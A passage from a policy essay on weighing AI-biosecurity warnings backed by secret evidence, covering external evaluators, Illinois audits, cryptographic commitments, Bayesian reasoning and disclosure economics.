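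They compromised by publishing the finding and dividing the underlying data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries to critical software. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the material. Researchers requesting access must give their name, affiliation and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign a usage agreement with non-disclosure terms. The material can be declassified when the risk subsides, and there is a procedure for transferring the archive to another body if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme in perpetuity.

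This is much better than asking people to trust Microsoft, because an approved sceptic can rerun the analysis. But Microsoft chose the gatekeeper and pays for the archive. The committee has to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist, and a pseudonymous critic like 1a3orn would probably struggle to qualify. A non-disclosure agreement could also make it hard for a critic to explain an objection in detail.

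Secrecy was also easier to justify in this case because the flaw could be patched. A flaw in an open-weight model has no such fix, so secrecy about it might never end. The archive would be easier to adapt to AI research. Researchers could deposit the chat logs from the Llama experiment, or Esvelt's transcripts, and a critic could then apply to a committee for access instead of asking the people they were criticizing. That would make it easier to set up the adversarial collaborations that 1a3orn wanted.

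### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" at his company. The argument for embedding is that a reviewer who sees only the finished model can miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that risks can arise long before release, and that many depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. In biology, for example, no test of a released model would have revealed that Anthropic had left the filters off.

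Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) acknowledges that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions for things like customer data and model architecture.

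Anthropic named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators too. SecureBio helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, so it is the natural choice to check biological findings. But one of its employees argued in 2023 that chatbots without safeguards would soon be dangerous, if they were not already, so its endorsement of a warning would be more convincing if a qualified sceptic had joined the review.

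Accenture is an odd choice of evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's own statement says that evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company. Accenture may meet the equity condition, but it would still risk losing business if it published something damaging.

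OpenAI announced its version on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work covers alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and the systems that monitor models. None of the four is there to check biological findings.

The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessment pilots still matter, because a later biological review could copy them. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter stay of six weeks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms in more detail. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence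 behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

Applied to biology, these rules would let a reviewer write that a company based its warning on a trial of eleven volunteers and refused to confirm why it stopped the trial early. Even with the evidence redacted, that would be better than saying nothing.

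Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell well short of what Altman had pledged. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected its relationships with them to deepen.

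Informal contact with staff is valuable because they know which experiments were left out of reports, but it may be risky for them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for violating its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about an unpublished trial.

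### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois passed the first US state law to require independent audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). None of it is in force as of December 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, but excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form without an AI model. This exclusion is close to 1a3orn's Principle of Substitution, so an auditor examining a biological assessment may have to check whether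 the company compared its model's help with what people can find on the internet.

A developer will hire and pay its own auditor each year, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe its method, the information it reviewed, and any material failures to comply.

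The audit tests compliance with the law, which is narrower than testing whether a biological finding is true. But the same part of the law forbids the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. It also allows only redactions necessary for purposes such as protecting public safety or trade secrets, and requires the developer to describe and justify them as far as it safely can. On a natural reading, an auditor could therefore object to exaggerated warnings and false reassurances, and question needless secrecy.

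The developer then redacts the auditor's report before publishing it. It has to justify these cuts too, but nobody outside the company automatically checks them, and the law promises the state attorney general only a redacted copy. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is

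$1 million / $500 million = 0.2%.

Davis Wright Tremaine compared the state laws in July and found that neither California nor New York required independent audits. California adopted further AI acts in September, so this may no longer be true there.

The only federal arrangement is a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September, in which each pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. CNBC observed that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much they would see, or whom they would report to. The accord may still have had some effect, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its embedded assessments supported its commitments under the accord.

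Another proposal is for governments to license private auditors, much as they license accountants. Licensing could set minimum standards and let the state remove an auditor who approved bad work. A developer could still choose the most lenient licensed auditor, unless the state assigned auditors to developers.

### Advocates with security clearance

Some courts have a procedure for handling secret evidence that AI policy has not yet adopted. In some British immigration and national security cases, the government relies on evidence that the affected person may not see. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, reads it and argues on that person's behalf, but usually cannot discuss the case with them afterwards. The US court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance can also appoint cleared outsiders to argue points that the government would not raise.

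Before acting on a claim based on undisclosed evidence, a legislature could appoint and pay a scientist with a security clearance to read the withheld material and argue against the claim in a closed committee session. Most reviewers try to be fair to a claim, but the advocate would look for flaws such as a missing control group or a single source that several offices have counted separately. An advocate assigned to Curveball's case could have asked why no American was allowed to question him.

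The procedure is slow, and an advocate who can't consult the people affected may miss an obvious objection to the claim. A virologist about to lose access to a research tool might know at once that an alarming protocol was in a standard textbook. The committee should therefore give the public at least the gist of the claim, so that outsiders can tell the advocate what to ask.

The table compares the arrangements as they stood in December 2026.

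| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Can the reviewer disagree in public? | Who pays | Covers biology? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US government testing | The developer agrees to testing by a state body | Models and some unpublished details | The institute decides | Taxpayers | Yes | In use, by agreement |
| METR's review of Anthropic's February report | Anthropic | Redacted passages, answers to questions | Yes | METR, from donations | No | Complete |
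| Microsoft's archive at IBBIS | An IBBIS committee approves applicants | Data and code, by tier | Yes, within a non-disclosure agreement | Microsoft's endowment funds the archive | Yes | In use |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic or OpenAI | Nearly what staff see at Anthropic, less at OpenAI | Yes, subject to redactions | Anthropic pays Accenture, while non-profits may use their own money | Possibly at Anthropic, not at OpenAI | Voluntary, just starting |
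| White House accord | Each company | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Voluntary |
| Illinois audits | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary | Yes, but the developer redacts the report | The developer | Yes | Starts in 2028 |
| Cleared advocates | A court or legislature | The secret evidence | Mostly behind closed doors | Taxpayers | They could | Not in use for AI |

### What a summary could say

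A company does not need a reviewer to disclose more than Anthropic did in 2023. Here is a mock summary disclosure of a biological trial, with invented details:

> We gave 120 volunteers without laboratory training a set of written planning tasks in biology. All of them had the internet, and half also had our model with its safeguards off. The volunteers without the model scored an average of 29 out of 100, and those with it scored 41, a difference of 12 points (95% confidence interval 5 to 19). Before the trial, we decided that a difference above 20 points would delay the release. We conclude, with moderate confidence, that the model helps novices to plan. We did not test laboratory work. We are withholding the tasks, the answers and the grading guide because they show where the model helps most. A reviewer chosen and paid by a government institute has read all of this material. She agrees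 with our result, but thinks our volunteers were unusually able. We have run two other trials of this kind and published both.

This paragraph would show a legislator the size of the effect, its uncertainty, the lack of laboratory work and one informed objection, without giving an attacker anything usable. The last sentence makes a selection effect harder to hide, because a former employee could contradict it. Anthropic could have written most of a paragraph like this in July 2023, but it had no control group to report, and any reader would have noticed the omission.

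### A fingerprint of a sealed document

A company can also use a *cryptographic commitment* to prove later that it has not altered a secret document. It runs the document through a hash function, a public mathematical procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, then publishes the string and keeps the document. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same one.

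If the document is short, someone could guess what it says. Suppose it reads "The uplift was 12 points". Anyone could run the same sentence through the function with every number from 0 to 100 and see which result matched. The company therefore joins a long random number *r* to the document *d* before it applies the function *H*, and publishes

*c* = *H*(*r*, *d*).

Years later, the company gives *r* and *d* to an inspector, who repeats the calculation. If the result is *c*, *d* is the document the company sealed. The inspector can confirm this publicly without publishing the document. The company could also seal each section separately and open only the harmless ones.

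In 2023, Amodei could have sealed the red-teaming results in a file, along with the probability he meant by "substantial". An inspector could have opened the file in July 2026, and nobody could then have suspected Anthropic of changing the results or the probability to fit later events.

A commitment proves very little else. It does not show that the document is true, and Curveball's reports would have passed the same test. Nor does it show that the company ran the experiment properly, or at all. The company could also seal ten contradictory forecasts and later open only the one that came true, unless it had to list every commitment in a public register. It could also refuse to open the file, so it should name the inspector and the date in advance.

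### Captured reviewers, scarce experts and leaks

People who distrust AI companies will also distrust reviewers whom the companies choose, and they have a point. Suppose a reviewer endorses 90% of sound claims and 30% of unsound ones. An endorsement is then three times as likely if the claim is sound. But if a company can quietly consult three such reviewers and mention only one who agrees, the chance of getting an endorsement becomes

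1 − 0.1³ ≈ 0.999 for a sound claim, and 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66 for an unsound one.

If the reviewers' errors are independent, that is a ratio of only about 1.5, even though none of them was dishonest. The company could avoid the problem by naming its reviewer before the review starts and letting them publish whatever they conclude. Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", so paying reviewers from a common fund would also help.

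There may also be too few people to do the work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that he expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Biology makes the shortage worse, since a reviewer needs to understand virology, statistics and AI models, and preferably should not have worked for the company. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the later start for audits in Illinois gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. However, a legislature that wants to know whether a particular warning is sound doesn't need an audit of the whole company, and six people are plenty to check one uplift trial.

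Every extra reader also makes a leak more likely. If each has a 1% chance of leaking, ten readers bring the risk to

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%,

which would be far too high for a working protocol. But most of the questions in this debate do not require anyone to read a protocol. A statistician can check the scores and the control group without learning which pathogen the tasks involved, and one virologist can read the dangerous pages on the company's premises.

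Third-party review only moves trust from the company to the reviewer. An outsider who doubts Anthropic must decide whether to believe a reviewer such as METR or SecureBio, and still never sees the evidence. Review is worthwhile if the reviewer would lose more by endorsing a false claim than by rejecting it, which is plausible for a non-profit that depends on its reputation and less so for a consultancy with a joint business to protect. Two reviewers with opposite prior views would be better, provided that each examines the evidence independently and does not assume, as a CIA official did in the Curveball case, that someone else has better sources.

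## How an outsider should weigh a claim backed by withheld evidence

Most people who hear a warning about AI and biological weapons will never see the evidence, and they may not trust the reviewer who did. They can still ask how much more likely the speaker would be to give this warning if the risk is serious than if it is not. If a company would sound equally alarmed in both cases, its warning gives them no reason to change their minds, even if it is sincere.

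This is a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds are the probability that the risk is serious divided by the probability that it is not. The prior odds are the odds someone assigned before hearing the warning, and the posterior odds are the odds they should assign after hearing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the warning if the risk is serious divided by the probability of hearing it if the risk is not serious.

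### One warning and two kinds of reviewer

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model seriously increases the risk of a biological attack, which means odds of 0.25. The company that built it then says it has alarming evidence that it cannot publish. The legislator guesses that the company would say this with probability 0.9 if the risk is serious and 0.5 if it is not, since companies can misread weak results or have other reasons to sound worried. The new odds are

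0.25 × (0.9 / 0.5) = 0.45,

or a probability of about 31%. The legislator should worry more than before, but should still think that the risk is probably not serious.

Now an independent reviewer reads the evidence and confirms the warning. If she would do so with probability 0.85 when the risk is serious and 0.15 when it is not, the odds become

0.45 × (0.85 / 0.15) = 2.55,

or about 72%. Suppose instead that the company picked the reviewer, and that he would confirm the warning with probability 0.9 if the risk is serious and 0.6 if it is not. Then the odds are only

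0.45 × (0.9 / 0.6) = 0.675,

or about 40%. The company's reviewer is slightly better at endorsing true warnings, but his endorsement is worth much less because he also endorses most of the false ones. A reviewer's credentials usually show that he would recognise a real danger. The legislator also needs to know how often he has told a client that there wasn't one.

Anyone who would raise their estimate if a reviewer confirmed a claim has to lower it if the reviewer declines to confirm it. If the independent reviewer declined to confirm the warning, the probability would fall from 31% to about 7%.

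All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for any real company. The method is still useful because it separates disagreement about the evidence from disagreement about how likely the risk was beforehand. Two people could agree completely about the reviewer, but if one started at 2% and the other at 50%, the same warning and the same independent confirmation would bring them to 17% and 91%.

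Multiplying the ratios assumes that the reviewer's verdict and the company's warning are independent, given whether the risk is serious. A mistake by the company must not make the reviewer more likely to make the same mistake. A reviewer who reads only the company's summary will usually repeat any error in it. If she would confirm the warning 85% of the time whether or not it was true, her ratio would be 0.85 / 0.85 = 1, and the legislator's estimate should stay at 31%.

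### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably trust one expert over a rival. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Secrecy hides most of the arguments and makes agreement and track records harder to interpret, but outsiders can still largely assess credentials and interests.

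According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, people can either assess a disputed issue themselves or assess the reliability of those who testify about it. Goldman chose to assess reliability because experts' training gives them such an advantage over laypeople. When the evidence is secret, even trained outsiders have little choice but to do the same, so a virologist who cannot see a company's results is in much the same position as a layperson.

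A listener can sometimes follow an argument and accept its conclusion on the merits, but not if the premises are secret. Goldman also described an indirect method. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more, even if the listener cannot judge the rebuttals. Secrecy makes this method less reliable, because a speaker may have a good rebuttal but be unable to give it. Outsiders can still judge how speakers handle criticisms that they could answer safely. In the dispute over the 2023 Llama experiment, discussing the lack of a search-engine group would not have helped an attacker, so "various reasons" was a poor answer. Goldman warned against being impressed by quick, smooth replies, since a skilled debater can give them without knowing much.

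**Agreement.** Goldman showed that a second expert who agrees with the first may add nothing. Let *H* be the claim, *X* the event that the first expert believes it, and *Y* the event that the second does. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is

[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)].

If the second expert is equally likely to follow the first whether the claim is true or false, the second fraction equals 1 and their agreement adds no evidence. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". This is so even if the second expert agrees with the first only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same in both cases.

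A second expert's opinion is worth more if that expert has separate evidence or has examined the first expert's reasons closely enough to catch a mistake. When the review is secret, the public usually cannot tell whether either is true, as with the officials who found Anthropic's results "disquieting" in 2023. An outsider should ask any endorser what they saw and whether it was enough to reveal an error.

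Credentials are public, so secrecy does not affect them much. But they show only that someone is able to judge the evidence, not that they have seen it. This is the difficulty with Andrew Weber's comments on Anthropic's five cases. Goldman also worried about biases shared by a whole field. Researchers may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders to attract funding, and their colleagues' endorsements will then have the same bias.

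**Interests.** Goldman cited a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This doesn't prove that money distorted the results, because companies may pay to study drugs that already look promising. It is still a good reason to discount a finding that suits its source and to take seriously one that doesn't.

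Which findings are convenient for an AI company depends on the audience, so an outsider has to consider what the company gains from each statement. Anthropic gained little by admitting the lapse in its bioweapon filters, so that admission deserves more trust than a warning that also advertises Claude's capabilities.

Goldman thought track records might be the best source of evidence about who is an expert. In 2000, a layperson could not have known whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, a layperson can conclude that the person is an expert without understanding the method.

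Warnings based on secret evidence rarely build up a record like this. Someone who says a risk is serious has a fair chance of being right by luck, unlike an astronomer who picks the right day out of thousands. A record also requires the public to find out who was right, which took over a decade for the Sverdlovsk outbreak and may never happen for Amodei's 2023 forecast. Even a real record can be too short to help. Meselson was right about yellow rain, but anyone who trusted him about Sverdlovsk for that reason would have been wrong.

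### What silence reveals

Economists have studied what a buyer should conclude when a seller withholds information. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, reviews "persuasion games", in which sellers provide verifiable information to influence what buyers do. Sanford Grossman, Milgrom and others established the basic result around 1980. As Verrecchia (2001) explains it in *Essays on Disclosure*, a rational buyer assumes that withheld information is bad and lowers the price until the seller is better off revealing it.

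The same reasoning applies to a speaker who wants the public to take a risk seriously. Suppose the speaker's evidence shows how serious the risk is on a scale from 0 to 100, every value is equally likely, and publishing has no downside. If the public assumes that silent speakers' evidence averages 50, everyone with evidence above 50 will publish. The evidence of those still silent then averages 25, so everyone above 25 will publish too. This continues until only speakers whose evidence shows no risk stay silent. So if publishing had no downside, saying "we have evidence but won't show it" would count heavily against the speaker's claim.

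Proof about biological weapons is not free. Verrecchia had shown in earlier work that when disclosure is costly, some information stays hidden even from a rational audience. Suppose publishing costs every speaker 20 points, perhaps because it reveals trade secrets. A speaker will publish only if the evidence, minus 20, still beats the average of those who stay silent. The dividing line is 40, because

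40 − 20 = 20,

and 20 is the average of everyone between 0 and 40. Silence still suggests a weak case, but no longer an empty one. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody would publish, and silence would tell the public nothing.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet even when disclosure would not harm the business. One explanation, which Verrecchia attributes to Dye, is that investors do not know whether the manager has any information. If publishing does a speaker no harm but there is an even chance that the speaker never did a study, speakers publish results above about 41 and withhold those below. When a speaker stays silent, the public's estimate therefore falls only from 50 to about 41.

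These explanations can lead to opposite predictions. In the model in *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023), managers disclose more often in a more liquid market if disclosure is costly, but may disclose less often if investors are unsure whether the managers have any information. An outsider should therefore try to work out why a speaker is silent before drawing a conclusion from the silence. Someone who says that secret evidence exists can no longer use Dye's excuse, that they may have nothing to disclose, and has to justify withholding the evidence by the cost of showing it.

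In biology, that cost is often highest for the most alarming evidence. Suppose speakers can publish anything up to 80 for free, but nothing above 80 because it would help an attacker. Then those between about 43 and 80 publish. The silent group contains everyone above 80, along with everyone below 43, who can hide among them. Its average is

(20 × 90 + 43 × 21.5) / 63 ≈ 43,

so nobody below 43 gains by publishing. About a third of the silent speakers have the most alarming evidence (20 / 63), and the rest have a weak case. This may be why believers and sceptics can each tell a plausible story about the same silence.

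An outsider can consider each missing detail separately. A protocol is hazardous to publish, but the number of participants in a trial and whether it had a control group are not. When a harmless detail like these is missing, an outsider can usually infer that it would not have helped the claim, because anyone with a good control group would want to mention it. That inference would have been right about Anthropic's red-teaming in 2023. It can fail, since RAND withheld the names of its two chatbots for no obvious reason.

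All of this assumes that speakers tell the truth in what they publish. Verrecchia distinguishes persuasion games, in which a speaker may be vague but may not lie, from "cheap talk", in which a speaker can say anything. In a persuasion game, a manager who expects earnings of exactly $1 per share can say that they will be "at least $1", and sensible investors assume $1. An outsider should likewise take vague warnings, such as Casagrande's "at least sometimes", in their weakest sense. If nobody can check the statement or punish a lie, even this reading may be too generous.

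Real audiences are often less sceptical than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran experiments in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback, and legislators rarely get feedback about biological weapons. But audiences can also be too suspicious. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, mention a finding that the highest-rated restaurants do not disclose their hygiene ratings. Their own research concerns speakers unsure what the audience wants, which seems to fit a company whose alarming result might persuade a legislator but frighten an investor.

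### Six questions about eight claims

The table applies the resulting questions to eight claims that rested at least partly on withheld evidence. The record column covers what is now known, which is sometimes more than people knew at the time.

| Claim | Specific and dated? | Method stated? | Independent access? | Speaker's record | Interest | Could it have come out otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
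| Sverdlovsk accident, 1980 | A named site and month | Mostly secret | Meselson saw reports but could not visit | Wrong about yellow rain a year later | Cold War rivalry | Yes, a map of the victims could have refuted it |
| Yellow rain, 1981 | Three named toxins | Partly | Other laboratories tested samples | Right about Sverdlovsk | Cold War rivalry | Yes, and most laboratories found no toxin |
| Iraq's mobile laboratories, 2003 | Seven production units | No mention that Americans could not question the source | None before the war | Had underestimated Iraq before 1991 | The case for war | Hardly, since analysts took failed searches as signs of concealment |
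| Anthropic's Senate testimony, 2023 | Two to three years, but no probability | Partly, without scores | A contractor and some briefed officials | None yet | Rules that could burden rivals, and Anthropic too | On knowledge, yes. On uplift, no |
| Llama experiment, 2023 | No date | In detail | Chat logs for some readers | An earlier exercise without a control group | A proposed law in the same paper | On safeguards, yes. On uplift, no |
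| Microsoft's screening flaw, 2025 | A specific finding | In detail | Approved researchers | Matters little, as others can rerun the work | Little obvious gain from alarm | Yes, the software might have caught the sequences |
| Chatbot transcripts, April 2026 | No forecast | Partly, without refusal rates | Seven experts read them | Esvelt had also supplied the 2023 test tubes | Esvelt wants tighter limits | Hardly, since testers chose what to share |
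| Anthropic's five cases, September 2026 | No forecast | Partly | Two experts, perhaps of the report only | Mostly right about models' knowledge, wrong about its filters | Verified access and a share sale | Partly, as it judged most of 35 projects ordinary |

The number of good answers is not a reliable score. The claims about Sverdlovsk and Iraq look similar in several columns, but the first was true and the second false. They differ mainly in the last column, which matters most because it expresses the likelihood ratio in words. If a speaker would have reached the same conclusion whatever the facts were, the ratio is 1, and none of the other answers can improve it.

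The yellow rain case shows that a good answer in the last column is not enough. The claim could be tested and it failed, but officials explained the failures away. The public needed to know the results from Porton Down and the US Army as well as those from Minnesota.

Some claims have parts that need separate likelihood ratios. Anthropic's 2023 red-teaming could have found that Claude knew little about dangerous biology, so the testimony was decent evidence that it knew a lot. But the red-teaming had no control group, so it was very weak evidence of uplift. A senator who weighed the two parts separately would have expected roughly what the public evidence showed three years later.

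Of the five AI claims, only Amodei's testimony included a date. It would be a mistake to hold that against him, because a speaker who never gives a date can't build the kind of record Goldman valued.

### From belief to action

A legislator who thinks a risk is 31% likely to be serious does not have to act as if it were 0% or 100%. Suppose a measure costs *C* whether or not the risk is serious, and prevents losses worth *B* if it is. The measure is worthwhile if the probability *p* that the risk is serious satisfies

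*p* > *C* / *B*.

A measure that costs more needs stronger evidence to justify it. Suppose *B* is 100. A measure that costs 5 is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, so the legislator who started at 20% should have adopted it before the company said anything. The warning changes the decision on a measure that costs 25, because it raises the probability from 20% to 31%. A measure that costs 60 is not worthwhile at 31%, or at the 40% that follows from a friendly reviewer's endorsement. It is worthwhile at the 72% that follows from an independent reviewer's endorsement.

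Many proposals in this debate would impose little burden by this standard, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, funding better tests, and requiring companies to say whether their trials had control groups. A permanent ban on releasing powerful open-weight models would greatly burden researchers and small companies, and the case for it depends heavily on uplift that nobody has publicly demonstrated in a laboratory.

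It also matters whether a government can undo a measure. If the risk turns out not to be serious, a restriction that lasts ten years wastes about ten times as much as one that expires after a year. Legislators often leave old laws in place, so the restriction should expire automatically. A model's weights cannot be recalled once they are released, but the release can be delayed. A developer could reasonably wait three months for a proper trial even if the evidence is too weak to justify a ban. Similarly, Powell's claim about mobile laboratories might have justified more inspections, but it was much too weak to justify an invasion.

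*B* is the loss that the measure would prevent, which can be far smaller than the total loss from a pandemic. So even though a pandemic could kill millions, many measures may still fail the test. If a pandemic would cause 1,000,000 units of loss and a law lowers its probability by one in 100,000, *B* is only 10 units. The law might also slow down work on vaccines, which would reduce *B* further. The same secret evidence is often the main reason to think that a law would prevent an attack, so weak evidence should lower the estimate of *B* as well as *p*.

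### Whether this rewards alarm

If a weak claim is enough to justify measures that impose little burden, people who want those measures have a reason to make weak claims. They risk little, since nobody can check the evidence, and many small burdens can add up to a large one. 1a3orn's demand that organisations making uncheckable claims be "absolutely above reproach" would at least discourage weak ones.

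False alarms lose their effect once people expect them. If the legislator learns that the company would give its warning with probability 0.8 when the risk is not serious, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.8, and the warning raises the estimate only from 20% to about 22%. But honest speakers lose credibility too, and the experiments by Jin and colleagues suggest that audiences learn slowly without feedback.

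It would be better to make an independent inspection of the evidence the first cheap measure that any warning leads to. The independent reviewer in the earlier example confirms 15% of false warnings. If a bluffer gains *G* from a confirmation and loses *L* from a refusal, bluffing pays only if

0.15 × *G* > 0.85 × *L*,

which means that *L* has to be less than about 18% of *G*. A fairly small penalty would therefore deter most bluffs, and an honest speaker with sound evidence would still win confirmation 85% of the time. A speaker who refuses the inspection without a good reason should lose some credibility too.

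Ignoring every private warning would create its own bad incentive by rewarding companies for false reassurance. Suppose a company would call its chatbot's answers harmless with probability 0.95 if they are harmless and 0.8 if they are not. Its statement should lower the legislator's estimate that the answers are harmful only from 20% to about 17%. The legislator should weigh Google's assurance about Esvelt's transcripts in the same way as Esvelt's warning.

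This method is hardest on an honest person who cannot show the evidence to anyone. A confidentiality agreement, for example, prevented Relman from naming the chatbot he had tested. An outsider who follows the method will give him less credence than his evidence may deserve. The company could correct this at little risk by releasing him from the agreement so he could show the conversation to a government reviewer.
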